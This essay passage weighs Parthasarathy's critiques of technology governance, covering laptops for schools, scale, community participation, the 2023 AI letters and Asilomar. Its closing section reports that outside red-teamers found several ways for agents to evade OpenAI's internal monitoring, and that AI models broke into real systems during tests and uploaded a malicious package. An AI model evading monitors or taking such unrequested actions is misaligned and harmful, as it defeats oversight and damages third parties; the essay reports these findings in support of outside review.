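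The gain in cognitive skills seems not to have lasted. *Laptops in the Long Run*, by Santiago Cueto, Diether Beuermann and colleagues, used ten years of records from 531 rural schools. It found no significant effect on academic performance or on whether students finished school or went to university, and some evidence that fewer students moved up a grade on time. Students became better with computers, but their cognitive skills were no better than other students'. Teachers made little use of the laptops in class, even though they had received some training.

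Parthasarathy and Katzman are right that the project failed to improve education, at least in Peru. But the broken machines and missing electricity they cite can't fully explain the failure if children used the laptops a great deal and still learned no more math. The teachers' role in the failure supports Parthasarathy's more general point that a technology depends on the people and institutions around it.

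Neither study tested her remedy, which is to ask communities first. Consultation might have exposed the problem with teacher training, but it might also have produced an enthusiastic request for laptops, since parents had little reason to expect that laptops would not improve test scores. The researchers learned this by randomizing hundreds of schools and waiting for the results.

### The case against scale

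One Laptop per Child also appears in Parthasarathy's first column for Science, in September 2025, along with the pulse oximeter and India's distribution of low-cost sanitary pads. According to the Ford School's summary, she criticizes the belief that distributing standardized products in huge numbers is the best way to help disadvantaged people. A product designed for everyone contains assumptions about its users that are most likely to be wrong for people unlike the designers.

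Investors add to the pressure. *The politics of scaling*, an academic article that her podcast co-host Jack Stilgoe co-wrote, quotes the investor Peter Thiel's advice to venture capitalists. He tells them to back only companies that could succeed "at vast scale", a standard that a monitor for one coke plant would not meet.

Two years earlier, she had used Indian sanitary pads as a success story. In Boston Review, she praised a government research council for working with a women's association to design and make low-cost pads that suited its members. The two examples are consistent if she objects to leaving out the users rather than to the product.

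Still, many of the technologies that have done most for poor people, including vaccines and mobile money, are standardized and work at enormous scale. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2024 that vaccination had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, mostly among young children. Measles vaccines work partly through scale, because a child who can't be vaccinated is safe only if nearly everyone else has been. Mobile money also gets more useful as more people join. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in Science in 2016 that Kenya's M-Pesa service had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty.

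Hepatitis C, one of her own examples, is a harder case for her. She cites American prices of $84,000 to $95,000 for a 12-week course of the new drugs as proof that markets fail poor patients. Egypt bought locally made generic versions for under $100 and screened about 50 million people in seven months, as Imam Waked and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020. This supports her complaint about patents, because the low price depended on generic competition. But Egypt used a standard pill and a national campaign, an approach very different from a neighborhood project.

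Some of her own favorite examples also involve scale. In her January 2026 column, which the Ford School quotes in *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026), she praises South Korea for linking research on diagnostic tests with patient care and disease tracking after an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory virus. She credits this national strategy for the country's fast COVID-19 testing. The Pittsburgh work also grew. *Smell Pittsburgh* (2019) presents 21 months of data from the same group's later phone app, which sends smell reports from anywhere in the city to the health department.

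The most important factor seems to be how much a technology's success depends on local conditions. A measles vaccine works in much the same way in any child, although delivering it takes local health workers whom parents trust. A laptop's educational value depends on the teacher. The pulse oximeter falls between the two, and the sensible response is to test it on people with all skin tones and then sell it everywhere. Parthasarathy's advice to treat the drive to scale "with curiosity and skepticism" is compatible with this. In her 2022 essay she goes further, claiming that grassroots solutions will be "more trusted and sustainable", but she offers little evidence beyond what supporters of an Indian program say.

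### Trust, and who counts as the community

Parthasarathy (2026) published the column *Repairing trust in science requires a more inclusive understanding of innovation* in January, during what she called "huge cuts in federal funding" for university research. Scientists had responded by explaining the value of their work in protests and opinion pieces. She doubted that this was effective because she thought the problem was a lack of trust, not a lack of explanation. She wanted researchers to help local people develop and get credit for their own inventions, and to press the companies that license university technology to keep prices low and old devices repairable.

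Some of this has worked on a small scale. After the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, residents tired of what they called "helicopter researchers" helped set up a center that, by Parthasarathy's account, must approve all research in the city. People may well trust scientists more after working with them as equals. But it's unclear whether that trust spreads to the millions who will never meet a researcher, and the political fight over research budgets depends on them.

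In *Considering “Community”*, a reply published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in fall 2024, an assistant professor of data science and media studies at the University of Virginia agreed with most of Parthasarathy and Katzman's essay but called the term "community" vague. The professor argued that anyone who uses it should specify who belongs, who is bringing them together and how. The example was university students, who can't refuse the software that monitors their exams or predicts their grades and have almost no say in whether it is bought. The professor suggested a permanent student council on technology.

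Pittsburgh shows why this objection matters. In Parthasarathy and Katzman's account, the community is the residents who breathed the smoke. But the plant also employed 173 people, and their union local's president said the closure had blindsided them (CBS News, *Company Says It Will Close Pittsburgh-Area Coke Plant*, 2015). Neither version of the story mentions these workers. The omission is odd for Parthasarathy, who told Congress in 2021 about the pain of low-income communities that lose their fossil fuel jobs. If someone had brought residents and workers together, they might have asked for the plant to be cleaned up rather than closed.

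In their chapter, Parthasarathy and Katzman also warn that marginalized people who are asked to participate may face too many requests, receive too little pay or serve as tokens. Some developers already ask such groups for input and then give them no real influence, which alienates them further. Parthasarathy and Katzman argue that people must be free to refuse, and that those who take part should receive fair pay and some control over the result. They point to a fund for disability and technology, set up by Borealis Philanthropy and the Ford Foundation, where a committee of disabled people spent a year setting the priorities and then chose who got the first grants.

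## The Received Wisdom and the debate over AI risk: the 2023 letters and Asilomar

Parthasarathy makes a similar complaint about the public debate on AI's dangers. In her view, technical experts and company executives decide which risks everyone discusses, while people already living with faulty software struggle to be heard. She argues this in her book chapter with Jared Katzman and in her writing about the Asilomar conference. AI's risks also came up often on the podcast she hosts with Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology at University College London.

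### The podcast

The two professors started The Received Wisdom in 2019 to discuss, without academic jargon, how to govern science and technology for the public's benefit. They usually talk about recent news and then interview a guest. Most episodes last about an hour, and their website offers transcripts and study questions. The first full episode came out in September 2019 and the thirty-ninth on April 22, 2024. The thirty-ninth was still the newest episode in July 2025, according to My Podcast Data's *The Received Wisdom*.

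The podcast often covered AI. The guests listed in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of The Received Wisdom* include Virginia Eubanks, who studies how software treats poor people, and Kate Crawford, who wrote a book about the material and human costs of AI. But none of the guests named in the episode titles works on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems, including loss of human control. In the notes for The Received Wisdom's *Episode 30* (2022), the hosts advertised a discussion of "the bizarre logics of effective altruism", a movement whose donors had funded much of the research on AI safety. A show about challenging received wisdom might have gained from inviting an AI safety researcher.

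In 2017 Stilgoe was a guest on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit that campaigns against existential risk (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). They talked partly about how to balance near-term and long-term risks from AI. In 2024 he made a BBC radio program called *How Real is the Existential Risk from AI?*, which he and Parthasarathy discussed in their podcast's thirty-ninth episode.

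### Stilgoe's "Weizenbaum test"

In *Episode 35* of The Received Wisdom (September 2023), the hosts returned from a summer break to discuss ChatGPT and other news. The reading list included Stilgoe's new article in Science, "We need a Weizenbaum test for AI", and one of the study questions was what is wrong with using the Turing test to evaluate AI. A machine passes that test if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human, whether or not it does anyone any good.

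Stilgoe named his alternative after Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and later became a critic of AI. The alternative consists of six questions, listed in IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* (2023): who will benefit, who will bear the costs, what the technology will mean for future generations, what it will mean for our sense of being human, whether it is reversible, and what limits it needs.

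Some of these questions are easy to answer for MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection software. The state stood to collect money, and unemployed people paid for the errors. The question about reversibility is more interesting, because the agency could turn off the automatic fraud findings, but that didn't return the homes people had lost.

IGC Publishing objects that this isn't a test, because it has no pass mark and two people could give opposite answers about the same system. That is correct, and the questions would work better as the agenda for a public hearing. A regulator deciding whether to approve a product would also need thresholds, which Parthasarathy and Katzman's impact assessment lacks too.

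The test is Stilgoe's idea, and his emphasis differs somewhat from Parthasarathy's. She mostly asks how a technology benefits and harms different groups. He asks that too, but he also asks about future generations and reversibility, questions that people who worry about losing control of AI would readily adopt.

In February 2024 the hosts interviewed Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They also discussed the British Post Office scandal and what it meant for regulating AI. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. A study question for The Received Wisdom's *Episode 38* (2024) is how it might be "problematic" to frame AI as an existential risk that governments must reduce.

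Their reading list included "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 article in Science by Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar and Nelson argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count, but they wanted to widen AI safety rather than abandon it. Nelson now calls her approach "thick alignment", which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* describes as a broader way of aligning AI with human values. She stresses public engagement and trust.

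### The two letters of 2023

On March 22, 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. *John Naughton & The AI Hype*, from The Philosopher & The News, notes that Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, also signed. *Using AI to cheat* (Coyne, 2023) quotes a passage in which the signatories worry that nonhuman minds might eventually replace us, but also about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs.

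The second document came on May 30 from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. It was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Parthasarathy and Katzman write that the discussion of existential risk began with "a letter signed by the CEOs of major technology companies in March 2023". They seem to have conflated the March letter, which called for a pause, with the May statement. They add that some people signed only to draw attention to present harms, citing an August 2023 Wired article about the March letter. But their description of the signatories fits the May statement better. Some chief executives, including Musk, signed in March, but the heads of the three leading labs did not. The discussion also predates both documents, since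 the Future of Life Institute had published a similar warning in 2015.

The mistake matters because the letters asked for different things. The March signatories wanted to stop AI companies from doing what they planned to do next. They also called for outside audits, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI, much of which Parthasarathy also wants. The May statement contained no policy, so signing it committed an executive to little. The suspicion that the industry used talk of extinction to avoid regulation is therefore more plausible for the May statement than for the March letter.

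### Did talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Parthasarathy and Katzman write that the letter frustrated advocates who had been warning about biased algorithms for years. They say these advocates' concerns "have had little impact" compared with the worries about existential risk. Other critics were blunter. Another podcast, The Good Robot, has an episode titled *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'*, with the subtitle "Doomsday or Distraction?"

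Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much different risks worried them.

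Reading the catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. They were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe in any case. Because so many participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people care less about discrimination.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence against Parthasarathy and Katzman's argument, because that argument was about influence. A person can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee has limited days for hearings, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes. Hoes and Gilardi did not study funding, lawmakers' time or newspaper space, and they measured reactions to a few headlines rather than to months of coverage.

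What governments did in 2023 only partly supports the complaint. Britain's AI summit that November focused on the most capable models and their possible catastrophic uses. But President Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, dealt with both kinds of risk. Parthasarathy and Katzman describe the order as offering guidance on algorithms in housing, criminal justice and benefits, and requiring developers to disclose the results of "red team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

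Parthasarathy's own comments at the time were more hopeful than the chapter. On ChatGPT's first anniversary, when she warned against seeing AI as an asteroid, she also told McAlpine and Wadley that she was "heartened" by what union leaders, the Biden administration and the European Union had done to regulate AI, though she thought much more was necessary. Those steps came in the same year as the two letters, so the talk of extinction can't have crowded out everything else. It may even have helped by making lawmakers take AI seriously, but there is no good way to know what they would have done without it.

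People worried about bias and people worried about extinction have both since lost ground to people who want fewer rules. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), the host, who served on a Canadian government task force on AI strategy, says four of its 30 members focused on safety and the rest were there to talk about growth. This is one person's count in one country, but it suggests that the first two groups may now be competing less with each other than with the third.

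Some campaigners never accepted the division. Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns on AI, discussed the "illusory divide" between AI ethics and AI safety in *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI*. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, hosted the discussion.

### What happened at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying, say, genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

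About 140 people met the following February at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that would increase with the estimated danger. These included physical safeguards, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

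Scientists have celebrated the Asilomar meeting ever since as proof that they can regulate themselves. Parthasarathy disputed this in an editorial for *Science* in January 2025. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she argued that the meeting strengthened the ideas that only people with relevant scientific expertise should guide the rules and that they should focus mainly on physical risk. In her account, Asilomar left Western scientists unprepared for the later fight over genetically modified crops. In poorer countries, civil society groups consulted farmers, some governments challenged companies' intellectual property rights in the crops, and a few imposed moratoria or bans. Western scientists dismissed these reactions, she wrote, and missed a chance to see how the technology was connected to politics, economics and culture.

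At a scientific meeting the next month, she added that Asilomar had neglected the consolidation of farming and the privatization of common resources. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025) says this was because "only scientists attended", which isn't quite right. Journalists were there, and lawyers addressed the meeting, where their warnings about liability made an impression on the biologists. Her main point still holds, because there were no farmers, patients or laboratory cleaners, and the biologists made the decisions.

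### The case for the meeting

Berg defended Asilomar in a 2008 essay for Nature. He pointed out that scientists had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA and that none, as far as anyone knew, had endangered public health. He also thought the scientists' openness had won them public trust. Some biologists came to believe that the danger was small from the start, which would make the safety record less impressive. But nobody knew that in 1975, so it was sensible to begin with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in.

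The Asilomar organizers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Participants had four days to decide whether to restart experiments. They could hardly have settled who should own modified seeds, eight years before anyone produced a genetically modified plant. Parthasarathy is more convincing about the decades afterwards, when scientists and officials could have invited other people into the discussion but mostly kept to technical safety.

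A 1976 episode in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supports her case. The city council halted some of the new experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents without expertise in the field to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones. The residents didn't panic, and they understood the science well enough to reach a reasonable decision.

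Wider debate can also do harm. India's environment minister held public consultations in seven cities before he blocked a genetically modified eggplant in 2010. Bangladesh approved the same kind three years later. When researchers there assigned it to farmers at random, it raised yields by more than 40 percent and reduced spending on pesticides. Those results don't resolve objections about who owns the seeds, but the delay may have hurt Indian farmers considerably.

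Parthasarathy also blames the Asilomar approach for a "growing crisis of public trust". Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the governance of biology and was a guest on her podcast in 2020, makes a similar argument in *Taking responsibility* (2025), that scientific self-regulation wins public acquiescence in the short run but breeds distrust later. The timing doesn't fit this argument very well, at least in the United States. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community stayed at around 40 percent from the 1970s until the pandemic. Asilomar may have contributed to distrust of genetically modified crops, but it seems an unlikely cause of a general decline that began more than 40 years later.

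### Asilomar as a model for AI

People worried about AI have borrowed the meeting's name and location. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to the same conference center, where they agreed on 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". These included principles on controlling very capable systems and on sharing the benefits widely. The pause letter of March 2023 quoted one in its opening lines. Parthasarathy gave her 2025 talk in a session subtitled "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?"

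Self-regulation is harder in AI than it was in biology. In 1975 most of the relevant scientists worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Companies now build the leading AI models with their own funds. Biologists observed Berg's moratorium, but no major AI lab adopted the six-month pause. Berg, Asilomar's chief organizer, ended his 2008 essay by warning that scientists should work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. Parthasarathy, one of Asilomar's sharper critics, agrees with him on this.

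### How far she is from AI safety in 2026

Parthasarathy has more in common with AI safety researchers than the dispute over the letters suggests, though she doesn't draw most of the parallels herself. In *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Chace reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, says people are asking how a few people in Silicon Valley can be allowed to take such risks with everyone's future. Parthasarathy could have said the same, apart from the part about humanity's future.

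Both sides also want to protect employees who speak up. Parthasarathy and Katzman propose whistleblower protections for the teams that work on equity inside AI companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's risks without retaliation. The dangers they listed ranged from entrenched inequality to loss of control and human extinction.

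Parthasarathy and the safety side also both want outside review, and the safety side has recent evidence for it. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. These findings support Parthasarathy's view that companies should not check themselves, but the reviewers were technical specialists who needed OpenAI's permission, and she wants reviewers with the power to keep a product off the market.

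Parthasarathy prioritizes harms already happening to people with little power, such as false accusations of fraud, while AI safety researchers prioritize harms that could be enormous or irreversible, even if they are uncertain. In 2023 it was easy to call these potential harms speculative.

That is harder now. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed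 similar break-ins by their own models.

These incidents were far less serious than extinction, and people discovered and investigated them. But the AI systems did damage that nobody had asked for, the kind of failure safety researchers had predicted. An audit for unequal effects on marginalized communities would not have caught it. The yearly evaluations that Parthasarathy and her co-authors recommended in 2022 would probably have missed it too, since they did not cover dangerous capabilities.

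The two sides also differ on who counts as an expert. METR's testers needed to know how monitoring software works, and a panel of residents could not have done their job. But residents could discuss whether a company should run such agents at all before it can monitor them reliably, just as sensibly as the board in Cambridge discussed recombinant DNA, once specialists had explained the facts.

Safety researchers mostly test the model. Parthasarathy and Katzman worry that disclosing red-team results will keep regulators focused on technical details when they should also study what happens once people use the system. The break-ins offer some support for both approaches. The configuration error was a fault in the setting, which a review of the whole arrangement might have found. But the models also continued despite evidence that the systems were real, and correcting the network settings would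 not change that.
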